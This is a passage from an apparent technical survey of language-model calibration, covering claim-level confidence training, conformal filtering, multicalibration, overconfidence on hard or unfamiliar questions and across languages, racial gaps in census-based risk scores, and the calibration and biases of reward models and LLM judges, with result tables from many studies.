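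Semantic entropy did much worse in a later comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 detection methods under the same conditions. The table shows the average AUROC of four of the methods on eight sets of questions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
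| Average token probability | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Li and colleagues drew five samples per question instead of ten, which makes the entropy estimate noisier. Two of their question sets also had lettered options, where grouping answers by meaning adds little. These differences may explain part of the drop, but semantic entropy's advantage doesn't extend to every setting. The probe had the benefit of training on labeled questions from the same sets.

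### Confidence claim by claim

To use this method on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. Sampling a whole biography ten times wouldn't work well, because one version might start with the person's family and another with their career. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average entropy over the questions identified false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

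Claim-level calibration generalizes this approach. A researcher splits each text into claims, obtains a confidence for each claim, checks it against evidence, and then computes the usual scores on the pooled claims from many texts. Claims from the same text aren't independent, because a model that confuses two people with the same name will get many facts wrong at once. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole texts rather than single claims.

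Combining the claims' confidences into one confidence for the whole text requires an assumption about this dependence. If ten claims each have a 0.9 probability of being right, the probability that all ten are right is 0.35 if they are independent, 0.9 if they are always right or wrong together, and 0 if there is always exactly one wrong claim. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained one version of a small Qwen3 model using the product of its claim confidences, which matches the first case, and another using the minimum, which matches the second.

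Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A language model compares the sentence with evidence and gives it a factuality score f. With f and the stated confidence c both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the main part of the reward is the average over sentences of

1 + [f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)] / R,

where R is a constant. The expected reward is highest when c equals the expected value of f. A confidence of 0.5 can therefore mean that a sentence is half right, or that it has an even chance of being entirely right.

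They used this reward with GRPO. They also tried DPO on pairs of texts that differed only in their confidences, which were the checker's scores in the preferred version and random in the rejected one. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the confidences matches the order of the factuality scores. The trained models rated fixed texts, so they couldn't improve their scores by writing easier sentences.

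| Method | Familiar type of topic: ECE | Rank correlation | Biographies: ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ (agreement among sampled texts) | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

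The original model's low ECE on the first dataset is another case of the constant forecaster, since its confidence hardly varied with factuality. LoVeC also had low ECE on biographies, which were not in its training data. But it ranked sentences only slightly better than LUQ. LUQ's scores measure agreement and were never fitted to factuality, so a simple correction might remove much of the difference in ECE. LoVeC's clearer advantage is speed. It was about 20 times faster because it needs only one text.

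Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to list individual claims, give each a confidence, and then write an answer from the claims whose confidence is above a threshold. They first tried adding a Brier term to a reward for correct claims, much like RLCR, but about 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. One reason is that GRPO compares whole responses, which differ far more in how many claims are correct than in how well the confidences match the claims' correctness.

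Their solution trains confidence separately, using DPO on pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidences. A later stage trains only the claims. Each right claim adds 0.4 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if its probability of being right is above 0.6.

On FactBench, a set of realistic requests for information, this raised the AUROC of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.541 to 0.667 and lowered its ECE from 0.162 to 0.136. The original model's confidence came from its token probabilities. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang explain that the original model gave uniformly low confidence on a topic where it was often wrong. That could account for its low ECE but not for its higher AUROC.

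The trained model's Brier score on FactBench was also poor, at 0.195, with 84.4% of claims right. If the accuracy and the Brier score cover the same claims, stating 100% for every claim would have scored better, at 0.156, and stating 84.4% for every claim would have scored 0.132. The training made the claims more accurate and the confidences better at ranking right claims above wrong ones, but the confidence values still needed correction.

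A model can also use its confidence to decide what to leave out. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the answer on the reliable steps. Its main results measure factual quality, not calibration. For Qwen3-8B, a score that rewards both the accuracy and the number of supported claims rose from 65.6 to 70.6 out of 100. A version trained to decline questions when unsure scored 30.2, because declining a question also discards any claims the model would have got right.

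### Conformal filtering

Conformal filtering removes low-scoring claims until the risk of a remaining error is below a chosen level. Suppose a developer has 99 texts whose claims have been checked and wants at most 10% of filtered texts to contain an error. For each text, the developer records the highest confidence score among its wrong claims, because deleting every claim up to that score would leave no errors. A text with no wrong claims gets a value of 0. The developer sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.82. The filter deletes every claim in a new text with a score of 0.82 or less.

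The new text also has a highest-scoring wrong claim, although nobody knows which it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, this claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The guarantee follows because the score then has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold, and the filter removes every error when it is. With n texts and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

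The filter meets the error rate even if the scores are uncalibrated or uninformative, but uninformative scores make it delete many correct claims. It can delete everything, since an empty text contains no errors. The guarantee assumes the checker's labels are correct. It also holds only on average over questions, so filtered texts might be free of errors 98% of the time for famous people and 60% for obscure ones.

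*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) aims for guarantees that hold for each prompt, which takes more data. The study generated 300 texts in each of eight categories, such as biographies and landmarks, and split them into one part for training a model of how the threshold should vary with the prompt, one for calibration, and one for testing.

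### Linguistic calibration

In 2024, Band and colleagues proposed another approach, linguistic calibration, which judges a text by the forecasts people make after reading it. A reader uses the text to answer related questions and gives each answer a probability. The text's author is linguistically calibrated if these probabilities are calibrated.

A training objective can apply a proper scoring rule to the probabilities a reader assigns after reading the model's text. Suppose the question is which of four rivers Canberra lies on, and the model's best guess, the Molonglo, has a 60% chance of being right. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the true answer. If the text states the 60% and the reader adopts it, splitting the rest evenly among the other rivers, the average score is −1.11. If the text doesn't mention the river, the reader gives each option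 25% and the score is −1.39. If the text asserts that the river is the Molonglo and the reader gives that answer 97%, again splitting the rest evenly, the average score is −1.86. The objective therefore rewards including an uncertain fact, but only with a suitable hedge.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Band and colleagues used PPO to train a model that writes phrases such as "I believe" into its text. These phrases are easier for people to use than a number after every sentence, but harder for software to process, so Zhang and colleagues left the method out of their comparison. Their results therefore don't show which approach works better. Linguistic calibration also depends on the reader, since a text tuned for people who take "I believe" to mean 70% will mislead those who take it to mean 95%.

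### Entropy calibration

Entropy calibration requires a model's entropy (how unpredictable its own text is to it) to equal its log loss on human text, so it doesn't involve right answers. The entropy of base models rises too high as a text gets longer. Cao and colleagues illustrate the cause with a simplified model in which each new token has a small chance of being one that training covered only once, and such a token derails everything after it. If the chance is 0.1% per token, 63% of texts derail within 1,000 tokens.

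More training data reduces this chance slowly, because human language always contains more rare words and ideas. Code has fewer rare items. At the rates Cao and colleagues measured, cutting the error to a tenth would take roughly 2,000 times as much data for code and ten billion times as much for ordinary text.

Instruction tuning lowers entropy, and it brought Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 models closer to entropy calibration, though the largest models ended with too little entropy. In Llama 3, tuning increased the calibration error, but Cao and colleagues suspect this was due to a problem with how their software split the text into tokens. Tuning also raised the log loss on human text, so the models became more coherent partly by losing variety.

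Tuning can improve calibration in long texts even though it often harms calibration on short questions. Base models are already well calibrated on short questions, so concentrating their probabilities makes them overconfident. In long texts, base models are too random, and concentrating their probabilities can help.

### How the definitions disagree

Suppose a model writes many biographies with ten claims each, states 80% confidence after every claim, and gets 80% of the claims right. Its claim-level ECE is 0. A reader who trusts each claim at 80% is calibrated, but a reader who ignores the stated confidence and believes every claim is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, only 11% of the biographies have no errors. A conformal filter with a 10% error rate would have to delete every claim, because all the claims have the same score.

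Semantic entropy could still separate some wrong claims from right ones, provided the model gives different answers when asked about the wrong ones again.

A model can pass or fail the entropy calibration test regardless of what share of its claims is right. For example, a program that picks each word at random, in proportion to how common it is in human text, writes nonsense but passes exactly, because its own output and human text are equally unpredictable to it.

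## Does calibration hold across difficulty, subjects, groups and unfamiliar questions?

A model can be miscalibrated in every subject even if it is perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose it answers equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, always with a confidence of 0.7, and gets 85% right in history and 55% in chemistry. Overall accuracy is 70%, so ECE is 0, but confidence is 15 percentage points too low in history and 15 too high in chemistry. The user in the earlier decision problem, who acts only on answers with a confidence above 0.8, would ignore every history answer. The average loss on those answers would be 0.85, compared with 0.60 if the user had acted on them.

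Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found such a case in Qwen3-8B's answers to computer security questions, even after correcting the confidence scores separately for each topic. Among answers with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The figures imply that the first group had only 34 answers, but even in a sample that small, chance would not plausibly produce a 26-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

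### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups of questions, not just overall:

P(correct | confidence = c, question in group g) = c, for every confidence c and every chosen group g.

The groups can overlap, so one question can count as both "medicine" and "high-school level". With a single group containing every question, the requirement is the same as ordinary calibration. If every question were its own group, the model would have to give 100% confidence to each right answer and 0% to each wrong one.

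*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. A lender could give every member of a disadvantaged group the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the group's average. These scores would be calibrated for the group, but the lender would unfairly turn down members who were likely to repay. Multicalibration protects those members if there are enough of them and a reasonably simple rule can identify them from the lender's data.

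Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied this to language models. Their basic algorithm corrects confidence scores using answers that people have already graded:

1. Round the confidences to a fixed set of values, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For each combination of group and confidence value, compute the gap between accuracy and confidence. Square it and multiply by the share of all answers in that combination.
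3. Find the combination with the largest result, and change its confidence to its accuracy.
4. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is small enough.

In the opening example, the algorithm raises the confidence of the history answers to 0.85 and lowers that of the chemistry answers to 0.55. Each change lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.15², so together they lower it from 0.210 to 0.1875. When groups overlap, correcting one can worsen the calibration of another, so the algorithm has to repeat its checks. It eventually stops because each correction lowers the Brier score on the graded answers, apart from small rounding effects.

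The main practical problem is overfitting, because some combinations of group and confidence contain very few answers. Detommaso and colleagues reduce it by correcting larger sets, such as all the answers in a group with a confidence of 0.7 or less. A separate multicalibration step also requires data that could have been used to improve the original predictor. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark tests in which ordinary calibration methods such as isotonic regression came closer to multicalibration than a separate step with its own data did.

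Questions to a chatbot don't come with ready-made groups, unlike a lender's records, which list attributes such as age. Detommaso and colleagues grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and by a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The table shows the Brier scores of Qwen3-8B's confidence on new questions after different corrections.

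| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary histogram binning. Grouping answers by their reasoning then helped more than grouping them by topic on every question set except PopQA. One reason is that the same error remained after binning in all six topics that Fedorova and colleagues plotted. Confidence was still too high for answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low for the rest. These results cover only one small model, and each correction worked best on the question set it was fitted to.

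### Hard and easy questions

Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Average stated confidence was 88%, and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging answers written by others, about half of which were false. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

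The registered plan did not include the comparison between tests, and the tests differ in more than difficulty. The logic results also come from only 86 questions, because the researchers dropped any that one or more of the 11 models had not answered in a usable form.

Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, that varies the difficulty and little else. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was only 9.6%. For the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

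Overconfidence rose with difficulty much more slowly in the five reasoning models than in the six chat models. Michael and colleagues measured this rise on a scale where 1 means that confidence did not change with difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73, while Claude Haiku 3 scored almost exactly 1. Average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The reasoning models were also mostly newer and more capable, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

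Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and named it the hard-easy effect. Some of them later objected that it can arise from statistics alone. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) gives an example. Suppose someone takes four equally hard tests, with a confidence of 75% and a true accuracy of 75% on each. By luck, the scores are 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The person seems underconfident on the two "easy" tests and overconfident on the two "hard" ones, because the same score is used to measure both the test's difficulty and the person's overconfidence.

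The ends of the confidence scale have a similar effect. Confidence can't exceed accuracy when someone gets every answer right, so any random error in the stated confidence looks like underconfidence. At the other end, someone who guesses between two options and gets half right can't state a confidence below 50%, so any error looks like overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of people answering general knowledge questions and found that the hard-easy effect almost disappeared once they controlled for these two problems.

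Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derives a general condition. If d is the accuracy on a test and f the average confidence, then across several tests

cov(d, f − d) = sd(d) × [sd(f) × corr(d, f) − sd(d)].

A negative value means overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, which is the hard-easy effect. The value is always negative when average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Even a person whose confidence is exactly right for each question will usually show the effect, because luck changes the test scores but not the confidence. Merkle concludes that the effect is not evidence of how people form their confidence.

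Luck can't explain the LifeEval results, because both the difficulty and the accuracy come from life tables instead of graded answers. Random error in the stated confidence could still contribute, since a probability near 10% leaves more room for error above it than below. Whatever the cause, a stated confidence of 34% misleads users when the guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the reasoning models gave much better values.

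### Languages

Instruction tuning on data in a few widely used languages can also make a model overconfident in languages missing from that data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier work on label smoothing to translated exam questions. The table shows average ECE on GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages, before and after tuning on two instruction datasets.

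| Model | Base | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, accuracy stayed the same while confidence rose. Label smoothing prevented most of the increase in confidence, also without using Yoruba data. Developers may therefore be able to limit overconfidence in a language without collecting training examples in it.

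Tuning harmed calibration less consistently on MMLU-ProX, a harder set in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 after tuning, an exception to the paper's conclusion that tuning makes calibration worse in all languages. The base models' accuracy was just 14% to 24%, so a low ECE may only mean that a model's confidence was low on every question.

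Training a model for many languages from the start doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Beyond the Final Layer* found that Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, while Aya, which was designed to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language, including English. In languages other than English, probabilities read from layers shortly before the last were better calibrated than the model's final probabilities. The paper suggests that training mostly on English affects the last layer most strongly. If so, some of the miscalibration arises in the final steps of the computation, and a developer with access to the model's layers could avoid it by combining several layers.

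### Predictions about people

A well-informed model can be both certain and calibrated on trivia questions, which have one right answer, but predictions about people remain uncertain because two people with the same recorded attributes can have different outcomes. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on such predictions using US census data. In the main test, a model read ten facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

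Cruz and colleagues obtained this probability in two ways, by reading the token probabilities of two lettered options and by asking the model for a number. The table compares the ECE of base and instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Letters: base | Letters: tuned | Number: base | Number: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
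| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

When the answer options were lettered, the base models' probabilities clustered around 0.5, so they tended to be underconfident. The tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. The two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but the base model was underconfident by 0.07 and the tuned one was overconfident by 0.22. The tuned Gemma models were nearly certain that each person had a high income, but only 37% did.

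Base models were poorly calibrated here, although they are usually well calibrated on exam questions with the same format. Good calibration on questions with known answers therefore doesn't show that a model can estimate how much an outcome varies between people. Tuned models gave extreme probabilities for income even when Cruz and colleagues gave them only a person's birthplace and race, which can't determine it.

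Asking for a number improved calibration for every tuned model in the table except Yi. The ECE of GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version, fell from 0.24 to 0.05. The paper concludes that tuning improves the calibration of stated numbers, but on this task it did so for only four of the eight pairs. A simple logistic regression trained on 1.5 million census records had an ECE of 0.03, so a language model is a poor choice where such data exists.

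Some models' errors also differed by race. With lettered options, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people an average of 0.17 lower than Asian people with the same actual probability of a high income. For the tuned Yi 34B, the gap was 0.13. If a lender approved everyone above a fixed score, Black applicants would need a higher actual probability of a high income than Asian applicants to qualify. These were the two worst models, and some base models had the opposite bias, so a developer would have to check each model separately.

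Calibration within every group would remove this gap, but it would not make all error rates equal across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of two cities, one with an 80% chance of rain every day and the other with a 20% chance. Among days that turn out sunny, calibrated forecasts will have predicted a much higher chance of rain in the first city than in the second. Making the average forecast for those days equal in both cities would make the forecasts less accurate.

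### Unfamiliar questions

A developer can correct a known difference between groups, but users also ask questions unlike any in the data used to make the correction. Kadavath and colleagues tested their predictor of correct answers, P(IK) (for "I know"), on unfamiliar questions. They trained one version only on trivia and another on trivia, arithmetic, predicting missing words and programming. They trained neither version on the math word problems in the last row.

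| Test questions | Trivia only: AUROC | Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Neither the trivia predictor's ranking nor its calibration transferred reliably to other tasks. On arithmetic, it ranked questions very well (AUROC 0.928) but was poorly calibrated, and training on arithmetic cut the Brier score by more than three quarters. On missing words, it ranked questions only slightly better than chance and gave nearly all of them low probabilities. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always assigning 50%.

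The trivia predictor was mostly underconfident on the new tasks, so unfamiliar questions don't always cause overconfidence. On math word problems, broader training turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Larger predictors transferred better. The predictor's probabilities also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to a trivia question or a useful hint for a math problem, even though its training included no such information.

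*LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) suggests why confidence training transfers only partly. The researchers trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the models' actual accuracy. In other subjects, they followed how strongly the model favored one answer over the others, whether or not that answer was right. The models learned to use the strength of this preference early in training and could do so on any dataset, but they learned to predict accuracy later and only for familiar kinds of questions.

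This fits the results of RLCR, which improved calibration much more on familiar kinds of questions than on others. It also suggests that confidence training will often miss errors that a model makes consistently. For example, suppose someone asks when Sydney stopped being Australia's capital, which it never was. If the model nearly always answers 1927, the year parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra, its confidence in that wrong answer may be high. Similarly, a model trained before an election may name the previous officeholder every time.

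### Very hard tests

Leading models had very large calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale AI uses the models' stated confidence to compute root mean square (RMS) calibration error. Unlike ECE, this measure squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so it is never lower than ECE with the same bins. The table shows Scale AI's results from February 2026, as reprinted in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives each model's share of wrong answers, which equals the error it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

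| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | RMS error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

Gemini was the most accurate model, but its calibration error was only 4 points lower than if it had claimed certainty every time. For Claude and GPT-5 Pro the gap was about 20 points, so they were noticeably less confident than Gemini, though still far too confident. The other three models had larger errors mainly because they got more questions wrong. Newer models have replaced most of these models.

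These figures don't show how overconfident the models are on everyday questions. The test's creators chose questions that AI models would find very hard. Juslin and colleagues found that people's calibration differs between selected and representative questions, even after allowing for difficulty. Errors in the answer key can also make the models look more overconfident than they are. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

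## Are models calibrated when they grade answers?

Models that grade answers are often overconfident, and their errors distort both the measured calibration of other models and the training of new ones. The two main kinds of grader are judges and reward models. A judge is a general language model that reads a question with one or two answers and writes a verdict or a score. With P(True), a model judges its own answer. A reward model, which developers train on human preferences for RLHF, returns a single number instead of text.

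### Reward models and human choices

A reward model's score for one response means little by itself. Under the assumption mentioned earlier for RLHF, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If a reward model gives two responses the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer either one. A gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring response a 75% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. Adding 5 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, but doubling every score raises a 75% chance to 90%. The reward model is calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring response in about 75% of the pairs with a gap of 1.1, and if the predicted and actual rates also match at every other gap.

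A reward model that is calibrated in this sense matches people's preferences, even when they prefer a false answer. If 75% of people prefer a polished answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital to a clumsy one that correctly names Canberra, a calibrated reward model scores the Sydney answer 1.1 higher.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that reward models trained only on judgments of helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. On a separate test, the largest model made three confident mistakes, all involving honesty. In the worst case, it strongly preferred a fluent explanation of US presidential elections with the wrong number of electors over a response that admitted not knowing how the elections work. The researchers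 had written the fluent response, so it was unlike the model-generated text in the training data. But many people might also have preferred it, in which case the reward model was predicting human choices correctly.

A well-calibrated reward model can look miscalibrated if a researcher records only the probability it gave to the response that people chose. Suppose a reward model gives its favored response 75% in each of 100 pairs, and people agree in 75 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but because the recorded outcome is always "chosen", its ECE comes out as 0.375. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that only a reward model that is always certain and always right could score 0 this way. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids the problem by including every pair in both orders, with opposite labels.

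*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), an early study of distribution shift, measured an ECE of 0.145 even before changing the prompts or responses. More recent evidence on unfamiliar questions comes from reward models that score reasoning steps.

### Scores for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores a solution after each step. Developers often read the score as the probability that the solution will end in the right answer, but that probability depends on which model writes the rest. A strong model might finish a half-written proof correctly 80% of the time and a weak one only 50%. The reward model's only input is the text, so a single score can't be calibrated for both models.

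*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error accordingly:

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂),

where q₁ is the success rate of the model the scores were meant for and q₂ that of the model now in use. With a score of 0.9 and success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, the reward model itself contributes 0.1 to the error and the change of model contributes 0.3.

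Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested a leading open process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on partial solutions by six language models in *Know What You Don't Know*. They estimated each partial solution's real chance of success by having the model that wrote it continue it many times. MATH500 contains familiar kinds of problems, while the AIME problems are harder and less familiar. The table shows ECE before and after their correction.

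| Model writing the solution | MATH500: before | After | AIME 2024–25: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

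Most of the error was overestimation. Park and colleagues report that it was worst for weaker models, which fits the MATH500 results, but on AIME the weakest model had the lowest ECE. That model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems, so scoring every answer near 0 would give about the same corrected ECE as the 0.004 it achieved.

Calibration doesn't matter if the scores only serve to pick the best of several solutions, because only their order counts. It does matter for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each has probability p of being right, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one right solution is

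N = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

If each sample independently has a chance p of being right, a developer who wants a 99% chance of at least one right answer needs 2 samples when p = 0.9 and 44 when p = 0.1. A developer who trusts a score of 0.9 when the real chance is 0.1 will draw two samples and have only a 19% chance of getting a right one.

In the experiments, Llama 3.2 1B got 47.6% of MATH500 right with 64 samples per problem. When the uncorrected scores set the number of samples, it drew about one per problem and got 22.8%. With corrected scores, it got 46.2% using 64% as many samples as the full 64 per problem. The correction retrains the last layer of the reward model to predict several percentiles of the success rate, so a developer can use a cautious estimate such as the 10th percentile. It generally worked better than temperature scaling and other simple corrections, which can't use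 the content of the problem.

### Overconfident judges

Models used as judges show the same tendency. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of one correct and one subtly wrong answer. They measured confidence as the number a model stated, as agreement among ten repeated verdicts and, for some models, as the token probability of the verdict.

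| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten verdicts | ECE, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.130 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 | 0.185 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.345 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |

(Accuracy is for the prompt that asked for a stated number.) GPT-4o did no better than a coin toss but was usually confident. Some weaker models did far worse, with Mistral-Nemo at 20.3% accuracy. The paper doesn't explain why, but it may have counted unusable verdicts as wrong, which would inflate those models' ECE. The more accurate judges were better calibrated, but all these models are now several generations old.

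When a judge model writes out its checks before its verdict, the probability of the verdict token can be useless as a measure of confidence. In *VERDI* (2026), that probability was above 0.999 for at least 99.4% of verdicts on three public tests, similar to the answer-token probabilities of the Qwen3 models that reasoned first. A confidence score built from the written checks separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.717 and 0.910.

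### Position, length and self-preference

Irrelevant features of an answer, such as its position, also shift a judge's confidence. Suppose a judge adds 1.1 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. If two answers are equally good, it will give the first a 75% probability of being better. An answer that deserves 75% will get 90% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds over both orders recovers the 75%.

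Smaller judges often have a strong position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the order of the two answers led to inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 favored whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on only one.

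Length bias and self-preference, the tendency of judges to favor their own outputs, can shift confidence in the same way. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove these biases, because it changes neither an answer's length nor who wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labeling answers as the judge's own or another model's also biases judges. The ownership bias described earlier is related.

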